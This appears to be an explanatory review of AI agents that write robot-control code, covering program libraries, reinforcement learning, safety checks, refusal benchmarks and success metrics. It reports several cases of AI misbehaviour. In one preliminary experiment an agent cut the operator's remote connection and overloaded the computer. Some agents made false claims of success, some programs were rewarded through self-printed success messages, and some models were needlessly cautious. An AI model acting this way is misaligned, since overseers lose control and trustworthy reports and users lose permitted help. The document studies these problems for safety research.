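The models' learning could also be very specific. In one test, a model had to plan a robot dog's whole route through an L-shaped corridor from a map, with no camera. Practice runs helped every model, and Mythos Preview did well after only one. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials after twenty practice runs.

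### Keeping what worked

What an agent learns today can help a robot next week only if it is stored outside the conversation. Researchers have tried storing it as single functions, as whole programs and in the model's parameters.

Fu and colleagues used their findings to build an agent, CaP-Agent0, which has a library of nine functions. Software extracted the functions defined in successful low-level programs from all 12 models, and Gemini 3 Pro selected those that kept recurring and weren't tied to a particular task. One of the nine selects grasps from above. CaP-Agent0 also uses written descriptions of changes and nine parallel drafts of each program, which another model call merges into one. It matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks, although the experts' programs ran only once.

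All this takes up to 66 model calls per trial. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, moved the calls to a practice phase. Their system starts with a simple repository, a folder of program files that together control the robot. A coding agent edits several files, tries them in simulation and submits a new version. The system accepts the new version R_new if its total score s on a few practice trials is higher than that of the version it came from:

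Σ s(R_new) > Σ s(R_old).

The system also keeps versions that are best on at least one validation trial, even if their average score is poor. A version that solves only the two-armed handover may contain an idea that a later version needs. At the end, the version with the highest average becomes the robot's program and runs without a language model.

| Task (100 trials each) | RHO, no model calls | CaP-Agent0, up to 66 calls |
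|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack two cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Re-stack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Insert a peg | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Hand over between arms | 86 | 20 |
| Average | 70.0% | 68.3% |

The averages are too close to rank the systems, and RHO's slight lead depends on the handover task. CaP-Agent0 leads 76% to 67% on the other six tasks combined. More importantly, a fixed program came this close with no model calls while it ran. CaP-Agent0 scored only 24% when it had to write one program and couldn't revise it.

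RHO's result also helps explain why the programs in the URAI experiment failed. Those programs had never been run before the trial that was scored. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues gave a coding agent one long session to prepare for all seven tasks, its programs succeeded in only 13% to 30% of trials, depending on the model. The version that reached 70% took 200 rounds of revision, which cost $2,821, while the best single session cost about $3. A program written in advance can work well if it is tested and revised enough under conditions that resemble the job. RHO's programs have so far been revised and tested only in simulation.

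In a preliminary run, Elmaaroufi and colleagues told an agent to stop writing fixed answers for particular trials. The agent instead cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer with processes. To protect the experiments from the agents, the researchers have since kept the scoring software and the practice agents in separate environments.

The third method, CaP-RL, changes the model. Fu and colleagues had the small Qwen model write several programs for the same task, ran them in simulation, and made the successful ones more probable. The training method, GRPO, compares each program's reward r with the average for its group:

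A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight programs lift the cube and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful programs get A = 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes the two successful programs more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group.

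During training, the simulator supplied exact object positions. With real vision software, a correct program can fail because of a bad measurement, and training would then discourage good code. The tests did use vision software:

| Task | Before training | After training | Experts' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
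| Wipe up a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |

The skill carried over to the real arm because the model had learned to write calls to functions that exist on both robots. The new code was also less specific to one size of cube. Before training, the model's code placed the red cube a fixed 5 centimetres above the centre of the green one, but after training it calculated that distance by adding half the height of each cube.

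All three methods keep whatever passed the test, including programs that passed only because the test was incomplete.

### Project Fetch

The experiments so far started with a robot that was already connected to the agent's software. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) included connecting it. In August 2025, eight employees with little robotics experience were randomly split into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software, and finally without human steering.

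The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot's camera and laser distance sensor, because online instructions conflicted and some were wrong. The other team gave up on the easiest method after reading a false claim about it, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Claude also made it easy to get distracted from the tasks. Its team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

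Claude Opus 4.1, the model that the team used, couldn't do the tasks alone. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the total times were:

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
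| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Three trials and two teams are too few to give a precise ratio, and experienced roboticists would have been faster than these volunteers. But the times were similar from one trial to the next, and much of the code worked on the first run.

Opus 4.7's program found the ball, walked the robot around behind it and knocked it towards the start, but still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The team that used Claude had got about as far the year before. After some practice, people using a hand controller did fetch the ball by nudging it gently and correcting each time it went off course.

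A little geometry shows why the nudges are hard to program. If the robot's nose touches a ball of radius r at a distance d from the centre line, the ball rolls off at an angle θ, where, ignoring friction,

sin θ = d / r.

For a ball with a radius of 20 centimetres and an error of 3 centimetres, θ is about 9 degrees, which puts the ball 75 centimetres off course after five metres. The program has to detect this while the ball is still rolling, work out how the last push caused it, and move the robot behind the ball again at a new angle.

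The earlier tasks gave much clearer feedback. An agent connecting to a camera can tell whether it is receiving pictures, and if it isn't, it can try another method within seconds. A bad push produces no error message, and the right correction depends on how the particular ball rolls on the particular floor. The robot can fetch the ball, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made it do so. Ilie and colleagues think Opus 4.7 could probably write one too, with more time and better supporting software.

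Trial and error also requires that the errors be harmless. During the first experiment, the team with Claude programmed its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The program ran exactly as written, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off before it hit anyone.

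## Checking a program for harm before it runs

The program that walked the robot dog towards an occupied table contained no error that Python could report. To stop it in time, someone or something would have had to judge what it was about to do. The right check depends on where the harm comes from:

| Source of the harm | Household example |
|---|---|
| The goal | "Put the hairspray on the hot stove." |
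| The reason | "Put the phone on the top shelf, so that Grandma can't call anyone." |
| The method | "Put the mug on the shelf", which the robot does by swinging hot tea over the toddler's head |

The phone program could be identical to the mug program except for one noun, so checking only the code or motion can't reveal the harm in it. Checking only the wording would miss the problem with the mug request, which shows only in the path of the arm.

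### Limits on functions and movements

The simplest check restricts which functions a program can call, for example by leaving out one for turning on the stove. But a robot that cooks needs such functions, and *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) points out that an agent can cause harm by combining calls that are each harmless on their own. One of its scenes is heating an empty pot, which involves moving a pot and turning a knob, both ordinary steps in making soup.

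Speed and force limits apply to every movement, whatever the program is for. They make collisions gentler, but the same force can do very different damage. Pressure is force divided by area:

P = F / A.

A push of 10 newtons exerts a pressure of 100 kilopascals over one square centimetre, about the area of a fingertip, and 100 times as much over one square millimetre of a knife's edge. A force limit that is safe for an empty gripper may therefore be unsafe for one holding a knife, and no force limit can ensure that a robot doesn't spill tea from a mug.

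Software can also check the space around the robot. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that a coding agent can work in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where mistakes do little damage, but that no sandbox can contain a physical action. Its system, Thea, measures the clearance in four directions just before the robot's base moves, then shortens or blocks the movement if there isn't enough room. The language model can't bypass this check. A filter like this would probably have stopped the robot dog. Thea doesn't yet handle force limits or safety around people.

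*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes a similar distance check that prompts the model for a new command after each rejection and stops retrying after a set number of failures.

Motion planners reject paths that would hit a known obstacle, but they depend on an up-to-date model of the room. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) describes the same weakness in machine tools, where a correct cutting path can cause a collision if someone has changed a clamp. Planners also have no information about what objects mean to people. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, asked models to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free space was a child's toy box. Models controlling a simulated arm put the knife in the box in 35 of 60 attempts. Motion planners were running throughout, but they treated the open toy box as free space.

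### Rules that hold at every moment

Temporal logic can state rules that a planner doesn't know. "Never move the knife while a person is within one metre" becomes

G (distance(person, knife) < 1 m → ¬moving(knife)).

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

No check before the program runs can settle whether the robot will obey this rule, because a person may walk in later. Software has to monitor the distance during the task and leave time to stop. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the knife moves towards them at 0.5, and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop. The gap shrinks by up to

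(1.5 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.8 metres,

so the arm must start braking when the person is 1.8 metres away. The rule also has an odd consequence. If the person comes closer, the robot has to stand still with the knife in its gripper, and it can't put the knife down until they leave.

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind for robots controlled by language models. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the translation. Before each action, software checks whether the action would break a rule. If so, it blocks the action and sends the model an explanation, and the model proposes a different action. The tests used 20 household tasks with five rules each, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it."

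The guarantee assumes that the software always has correct information about which facts are true and what each action will change. Yang and colleagues could read the facts from the simulator, but a camera in a real kitchen might not detect a child behind the table.

Later systems allow for some of this uncertainty. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes methods that calculate every position the robot could reach in the next moments and reject a plan if any of them is unsafe.

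### Proofs about the code

Other recent work checks the program itself. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), a language model writes down the task's objectives and constraints, then writes the robot's code. A solver checks the code against the constraints and returns any violations for the model to fix. The weakness is that the same model writes both the constraints and the code, so if it omits a nearby toddler from the constraints, code that ignores the toddler will pass.

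A solver such as Z3 can prove that a rule holds for every valid input, which no number of test runs can do. It does this by looking for an input that would break the rule and showing that none exists. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used Z3 to prove three safety properties of model-written industrial control code. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, fast enough to reject unsafe candidates while the model is still searching for a good one.

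The audit tool also had bugs. For 63 programs, it had proved a property of a leftover constant instead of the value the program calculated.

A correct proof could still miss the unit mistake in the mug program, because Z3 would check the comparison with 0.9 but not whether `surface_height` returns metres.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a system that analyses the hazards in a spoken or written command before any code exists, then accepts, rejects or defers the command. Each accepted task gets a "contract" of conditions that the software enforces later. SafeGate is one of the few automatic checks that could find harm in a goal before the robot has planned a movement.

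### Rehearsal

A trial run can reveal problems that are hard to see in code. In *RoboCritics* (2026), GPT-4o writes a program, and software records the robot's position at each step of a run. Checks written by robotics experts then examine the record. One detects pinch points, where two parts of the arm come close enough to trap a hand. The user approves the corrections before the program goes to the physical robot.

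Running the program in simulation first could catch a robot swinging hot tea over a toddler's head, but only if the simulation includes a toddler and someone has written a check for hot drinks. Most simulators treat bleach and water as the same liquid. Alt had to label the simulated liquids and write rules for each task, because the physics alone would not have shown that a mixture was dangerous.

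### Refusal by the model

A language model may detect a hazard such as bleach without a hand-written rule, but early results were poor. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave hazardous household tasks to nine agents. The highest refusal rate was 10%, and five agents refused none. Many of the agents caused little harm only because they planned badly. *SafeMind* (2025) raised refusal rates on the same benchmark by adding a separate safety module to a GPT-4o agent.

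Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model recognises physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built the second version from hospital injury reports and the operating limits of robots. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that models tested on this version understood danger better in text than in video, and that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body.

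Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* describes the newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which also tests decisions, such as whether a model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA and asks for human help when uncertain. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and advises against relying on the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

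A model that recognises a danger in conversation may not avoid it when controlling a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver in a toaster. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, 25% when they had to write a robot program, and 19% when they chose the gripper's movements from camera images. Six of the models also controlled a real robot this way and refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

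Some of these failures happened because the models didn't recognise the objects. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised a doll. But telling the models what the objects were didn't help. Given the same list of objects, they usually refused the burner and toaster tasks when asked for a plan in text, but they never refused them when controlling the arm. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 real trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21.

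Alt's study covers a more common problem, in which the request is harmless but the scene contains a hazard. Each model attempted eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a household, ten times in each of six settings. The settings ranged from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The study also measured needless caution by giving models matching tasks without the hazard and counting how often they refused or stopped to ask a question.

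| Model | Hazardous action, chat | Hazardous action, simulated arm | Harmless tasks not completed, robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% across all settings | 11–31% across all settings | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

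The last column overstates caution because some of the harmless tasks failed when a movement failed. But the GPT models did often stop to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. They also declined 84% of robot-control attempts in which there was a safe way to do what the person wanted. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way in 53% of these attempts, more often than any other model.

Overall, the model flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe attempts. DeepSeek's reasoning, for example, included a warning that mixing two bottles would release chlorine gas and a plan to mention this in its final report, but the model poured anyway. Logging a warning therefore does not replace a check that can stop the arm.

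The two studies' results differ for the strongest models. All seven models tested by Sun and colleagues refused less often when they controlled a robot, while Alt found no such change in the closed models, including GPT-6 Astra. Alt's models called ready-made skills and had a function for speaking to the operator. The models in Sun and colleagues' experiment mostly controlled the robot by choosing positions or joint angles from images, which may have distracted them from the purpose of the movement. Neither study tests this explanation, and both use only a few tasks.

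### Counting both kinds of mistake

A robot that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, therefore had models choose among several responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, or proceed with safety constraints. Tasks already under way added two more, recovering from a failure and calling a human. These are some of the results for 1,092 tasks with a single image:

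| Model | Proceeded with a harmful goal | Didn't simply proceed with a safe task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.0% | 1.9% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 25.2% | 1.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 0.4% | 96.2% |

The last column counts unnecessary questions and precautions as well as refusals, so the figure for Opus 5.5 does not mean that it refused half of the safe tasks. A needless precaution such as "I'll hold it level" does little harm. But the models only described what they would do, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the near-zero rates of accepting harmful tasks may not hold when the models control a moving arm.

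When a task already under way called for constraints, GPT-6 Astra sometimes identified both the risk and the correct response, but its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time.

### The Embodied Safety Exam

The Embodied First Exam includes a safety section, the Embodied Safety Exam, in which agents have to act. It has 72 simulated tasks, 50 of them in the exam's harder core set, and uses robots with one arm, two arms or a mobile base. It pairs hazardous requests, which an agent must refuse, with harmless ones of the same kind, which it must complete. Some hazards are hidden or appear only during the task.

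A verifier scores each attempt by what physically happens in the simulation, so a warning followed by a dangerous movement doesn't count as safe. An attempt that does nothing fails every task, including the hazardous ones.

Eight agents attempted each core task once, and Wang and colleagues analysed 314 failures, more than seven in ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent on the exam as a whole, failed 13 of the 50 tasks that at least one other agent passed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed eight of those 13, and Gemini 4 Argon passed the other five. No other section had so many tasks on which a lower-ranked agent beat Astra. Some of this is probably luck, since each agent had only one attempt per task, but general skill with robots evidently doesn't guarantee a good result on safety.

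Not all of the failures are safety lapses, since an agent can also fail by dropping a harmless jar. The agent broke a rule of the task in 24% of the failures. Some agents reached every stage of the goal but still failed, mostly because they had broken a rule along the way.

The three strongest agents did better on ManiGuard, another safety-related section, where they passed at least 60% of their attempts. The instructions there state the safety rules, so the agents don't have to discover the hazard. ManiGuard has only seven core tasks, but the result suggests that users should include known safety concerns, such as the presence of a toddler, in their instructions.

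### Human approval

A person can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a parent might see a preview of a mug on the bottom shelf and object. But most parents can't read Python or temporal logic, so the robot has to show them the planned result in pictures or plain words, and that summary may leave out the dangerous part.

Having the person who made the request approve the program can't prevent harm if their goal or reason is harmful. For example, someone who wants the phone out of Grandma's reach will approve a program that moves it away from her.

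Asking a person too often also causes problems. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples. Afterward, the models made better decisions overall but more often called for a human when the robot could have recovered by itself. People who have to approve dozens of harmless movements may stop reading the requests.

### How much a stated reason should count

A robot can rarely check why somebody wants something. It can still weigh the reason with Bayes' rule, as in the example of the two shelves. Suppose that 1% of requests to put a phone out of reach are attempts to isolate someone. If 20% of the people behind those requests would say "so that Grandma can't call anyone", but only 0.1% of other people would, the probability of harm rises to

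(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.67.

Suppose the person says "Grandma knows about it" instead, and that 50% of the harmful group and 60% of the others would say this. The probability falls only from 1% to 0.8%. Reassurance is easy to give whether or not it is true, so it should change the estimate very little.

Models differ in how much weight they give an operator's insistence. When a model declined a hazardous task in Alt's study, a scripted operator insisted without adding any information about the hazard. Models gave way in 10% of these cases in chat and 22% when controlling a robot, usually after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original hazardous instruction in only 2 of 220 robot-control attempts, but acted in 54 more after the operator insisted. The GPT models never gave way. Holding firm was right in these tests, but a real operator may know something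 the robot doesn't, such as that a bottle has the wrong label. Alt suggests that operators should have to acknowledge the specific hazard when they override a refusal, and that robots need rules about who may do so.

How much evidence the robot needs for a stated reason also depends on whether the reason adds or removes a restriction. The parent's remark about the toddler adds one. If it is false, the mug ends up on a higher shelf than necessary, so the robot can act on the remark without proof. "The can is empty" would remove a restriction on putting hairspray near the stove, and if that is false, the can could explode. The robot should keep the can away from the heat unless it has better evidence than the remark.

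A harmful-sounding reason doesn't always justify a refusal. Someone who says "Hide the car keys so that Grandpa can't find them" may want to trap him at home, or he may have dementia and no longer be safe to drive. The robot can't tell which from the sentence, and refusing could leave the keys with someone who shouldn't drive. Before moving them, it could ask what the worry is or ask another family member to confirm the request.

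## Measuring whether the robot succeeded

A program that passes every safety check can still leave the mug on the table. Researchers use the word "success" for at least three different results, and the parent cares most about a fourth:

| Result | How to check it | How it can hold without the next one |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Python reports no error | The motion planner rejects the path to the shelf, and the program ignores the rejection |
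| The motion completes | The arm reaches its targets | The fingers closed beside the handle, so the arm carries nothing |
| The stated goal holds | The mug is on the shelf | It is on the bottom shelf, within the toddler's reach |
| The outcome serves the reason | The toddler can't get the mug | |

A later result can also hold without an earlier one. If the program crashes on its last line, after the gripper has released the mug on the shelf, the robot has still met the stated goal. If the robot puts the mug on the high counter instead, it satisfies the reason for the goal but not the goal itself.

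*CodeActionBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, recorded program errors, movements and outcomes separately. These are four of the nine combinations of model and harness that it tested:

| Model | Programs that ran without an error | Movements completed | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.5% | 85.2% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94.5% | 78.0% | 20.0% |
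| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.7% | 75.2% | 2.7% |

The columns count different things, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless. But error-free code is a poor predictor of whether the robot reaches the goal. Sonnet 5 reached it in only 2 of 75 attempts, even though its programs hit errors slightly less often than Opus 5's.

An older model, o4-mini, showed a similar pattern in *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), where it programmed a simulated arm to rearrange cubes into letters. After the researchers changed the available functions, all 20 programs were valid, but only 4 completed the task. When they constrained the prompt instead, 14 programs were valid and 7 completed the task.

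### A verifier that the agent can't consult

*CodeActionBench* has 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, including stacking bowls, opening a microwave and hanging a mug on a rack. Each of the nine configurations attempted every task three times, and 184 of the 675 attempts (27.3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 2.7% for Sonnet 5 to 73.3% for Astra.

The agent receives colour images, joint readings and finger contact reports. The verifier reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator, and the agent never receives the result. In 21 tasks the verifier checks the scene when the attempt ends, so an agent that stacks the bowls and then knocks one off fails. In the other four, such as pressing a stapler, it checks whether a required event happened during the attempt. The benchmark also has a working solution for each task that uses exact object positions but the same robot functions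 as the agent, so every task is physically possible within its limits.

A pass or fail doesn't show how far an attempt got, so the benchmark also defines two kinds of checkpoint. The 72 spatial checkpoints record whether the gripper reached the right region, and the 55 subgoal checkpoints record whether the objects were in the required state. For the mug rack, the gripper has to come within 5 centimetres horizontally of a suitable grasp and later within 3 centimetres of the hanging position. The subgoal checkpoint requires the mug to line up with the rack at the right height, so a gripper that arrives without the mug passes only the spatial checkpoint.

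On average, Astra reached 87.3% of the spatial checkpoints and 76.0% of the subgoals, while Opus 5 reached 73.6% and 60.6%. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, there is no confirmation in the records that the gripper arrived where it needed to be. In another 77, there is no confirmation that it gained control of the object. In 122, the gripper arrived but didn't achieve the required state, or achieved that state and later lost it. Failures after arrival made up more than half of the total for Astra and Opus 5, so the stronger models more often found the right place and then had trouble with holding, contact or placement.

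### Claims of completion

A parent in the next room has no verifier and may have to rely on the robot's report. Agents in *CodeActionBench* were supposed to end each attempt by stating whether they had succeeded. Opus 5 ran in two harnesses, the benchmark's own and Claude Code:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5, benchmark's harness | Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success, had succeeded | 54 | 36 | 30 |
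| Claimed success, had failed | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Claimed failure, had failed | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed failure, had succeeded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 12 | 21 |

Astra's claims of success were correct 95% of the time (54 of 57). Opus 5's were correct 73% of the time in both harnesses. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 19 false claims of success but had only 15 successful attempts, so most of its claims must have been false.

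All the missing claims in the table come from attempts that ran out of tool calls or simulated time. They would leave the parent without an answer, but they aren't wrong judgments. Across all nine configurations, 70% of failed attempts ended without a claim.

An attempt can also fail because the system assesses its progress incorrectly. In a mug-hanging attempt that Wang and colleagues describe, Astra reported that the peg was through the handle, then opened the gripper. The mug slipped off and fell to the table as the gripper withdrew. Two more tries failed.

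### The Embodied First Exam

That attempt comes from the Embodied First Exam, the November 2026 exam that includes the soccer match and the Embodied Safety Exam. It has 1,156 tasks for 47 robots, and Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on a core set of 456. An agent can face the same task in up to three settings, with the same starting scene, success rule and time limit:

| Setting | What the agent can observe | Resets | Does the simulation wait while the agent reasons? |
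|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cameras, depth and joint readings | None, unless the task allows some | Yes |
| Realtime | The same | The same | No |
| Privileged | Everything in the simulator | Unlimited | Yes |

In the Privileged Setting, the agent practises in its own copy of the simulator. It usually submits a recording of robot movements, which the verifier replays from the original starting scene, so editing the simulator's data to move the mug doesn't help. Wang and colleagues intend this setting to give an approximate upper limit and to produce training data, not to represent real use.

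| Agent | Standard, 456 tests | Privileged, 391 tests | Realtime, 54 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |

The other four agents each solved less than 7% of the Standard tests. The columns cover different sets of tasks, so the fairest comparison uses the 391 tasks that have both a Standard and a Privileged test. On those, Astra solved 77% with full access to the simulator and 30% with only the robot's sensors.

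These percentages depend on which tasks entered the core set. Wang and colleagues left out tasks that they judged easy or that GPT-6 Luna solved in a screening run, unless the people who wrote a group of tasks asked to keep them. Scores on the whole exam would therefore be higher. Luna belongs to the same model family as Astra. If the two models find the same tasks easy, the screening removed tasks that Astra would have solved, and Astra's lead over Claude and Gemini may be understated.

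### Exact positions and second chances

Wang and colleagues gave Astra some of the missing advantages back, one at a time, on the 391 tasks:

| What Astra had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The ordinary sensors and limits | 28% |
| The exact state of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 53% |
| Both | 68% |
| The full Privileged Setting | 77% |

The first figure is 28% and not 30% because these runs used the Realtime version of tasks where timing is essential.

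Resets helped more than exact positions did. With resets, 14% of Astra's successes came in its first episode, while 66% came in an episode that began from a saved state. Astra could save the state just before a difficult grasp and retry only the grasp until it worked. A robot in a real kitchen can't undo a spill, so a score with resets mostly shows that the agent can find a motion that works, given enough tries.

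The difference in failure rates between the settings was largest where tasks needed precision. Wang and colleagues divided tasks into stages, such as opening the fridge, putting the tomato inside and closing the fridge. Assembly stages failed 34% of the time in the Privileged Setting and 80% in the Standard Setting. Stages that involved placing an object failed 23% and 35% of the time, respectively. In one Standard Setting attempt, Opus 5.5 tried to fit a fan's front guard while holding it 36 to 39 degrees off the correct axis, although the guard fits only within 5 degrees.

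Exact positions hardly helped with such errors. Of 91 Standard tests that Astra had failed at a precise stage, it solved 21% when it could query the exact state, 19% in a repeat run without that help, and 36% with resets. Exact positions helped more at 97 coarser stages, such as putting something into a container, where they raised the share solved from 14% to 34%. Perhaps precise fitting depends on how parts behave once they touch, which can't be read from a list of positions. The stage labels can't be used to test this because they don't separate perception errors from control errors.

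Different agents tended to fail at the same stage of a task. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same Standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance. A task's most common failure stage was usually its first. It also tended to be the same with and without privileged access, even excluding tasks where it was the first stage in both settings. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the task rather than the particular model. Language models labeled the failure stages, and GPT-6.1 Sol, another relative of Astra, wrote most of the labels, which could affect comparisons between agents.

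### How much 75 attempts can show

Astra's 73.3% in *CodeActionBench* comes from 55 successes in 75 attempts. Another 75 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 55/75 and n = 75, the result is about 62% to 82%. Astra solved 15 of the 25 tasks in all three attempts, and for 15 of 25 the interval is much wider, about 41% to 77%.

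The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but three attempts at one task aren't. They begin with the same objects in the same places, seen from the same angle. If the mug's handle is hard to see in one attempt, it is equally hard to see at the start of the other two. Astra's results show the effect:

| Successes in three attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
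| Expected if every attempt had an independent 73.3% chance | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

There are too many tasks at the two ends. A standard correction replaces n with a smaller effective number of attempts,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Here ρ is about 0.54, so the 75 attempts are worth about 75 / (1 + 2 × 0.54) ≈ 36 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 57% to 85%.

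That wider interval is the right one for predicting how Astra would do on new tasks of the same kind, although it assumes the 25 tasks are a random sample, which they aren't. For another round on the same 25 scenes, the interval is narrower, roughly 66% to 80%, because their difficulty wouldn't change.

Repeated attempts also allow different headline numbers. If a robot has an independent 50% chance each time, it succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, but it succeeds all three times with probability only 0.5³ = 12.5%. The choice can even reverse a ranking:

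| | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.3% | 22 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Opus 5, benchmark's harness | 49.3% | 19 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 45.3% | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Opus 5 solved more tasks at least once in the benchmark's harness, but it solved more tasks on every attempt in Claude Code. "At least once" is a reasonable measure when somebody can check the result and retry freely, such as when collecting training data in simulation. A parent who asks once would care about the success rate, and one who asks every day might care most about the last column.

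The Embodied First Exam has many more tasks, but each agent attempts each test only once. In a rough repeat of the tests Astra had failed at precise or coarse stages, with the success signal hidden, it solved about one in six. Small gaps between agents, such as Opus 5.5's 114 Standard tests and Gemini 4 Argon's 110, are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. In smaller studies, even large gaps can be due to luck. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of prompting o4-mini, and it succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with one method and 7 of 20 with the other. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five.

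### Ways a score can mislead

A wider sample doesn't help if the verifier is wrong. The easiest mistake is to believe the program:

```
place_at(spots[0])
print("SUCCESS: the mug is on the shelf")
```

The second line prints the same words whether or not the mug is there. Huang and colleagues found a related problem when they audited their training runs. Their software added a position check to the end of each model-written program, then read the reward from printed output that the program could also write to. In the main run, at least 19 programs were rewarded for success although, according to their logs, cubes were in the wrong place. One cube was 95 centimetres from its target, and the tolerance was 5 centimetres.

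The logged success rate rose from 31.6% to 35.3% during training. The researchers had saved only one program for each instruction, so they can't tell how much of the rise was real. Scoring errors also affect what the model learns. Huang and colleagues have since built a separate supervisor that controls the simulator and does the scoring, but they haven't yet used it on model-written programs.

An independent checker can still be too loose or too strict. *CodeActionBench* adapted its rules from an older benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. A check based on absolute height could have accepted bread that the robot was still holding above the pan, so the new rule requires both grippers to have let go. Other rules were too strict. One required each of two shoes to be in a particular place in the box, which the instruction didn't specify, so it would have failed a correct placement.

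Wang and colleagues test their checkers before use. For every task, the checker must report failure if the robot does nothing and success if it runs a reference solution, when there is one. They also instruct an agent to pass the tasks without solving them, and they fix the checker if the agent succeeds. Many rules require the goal to hold for a short time, so that a mug falling past a shelf doesn't count as being on it.

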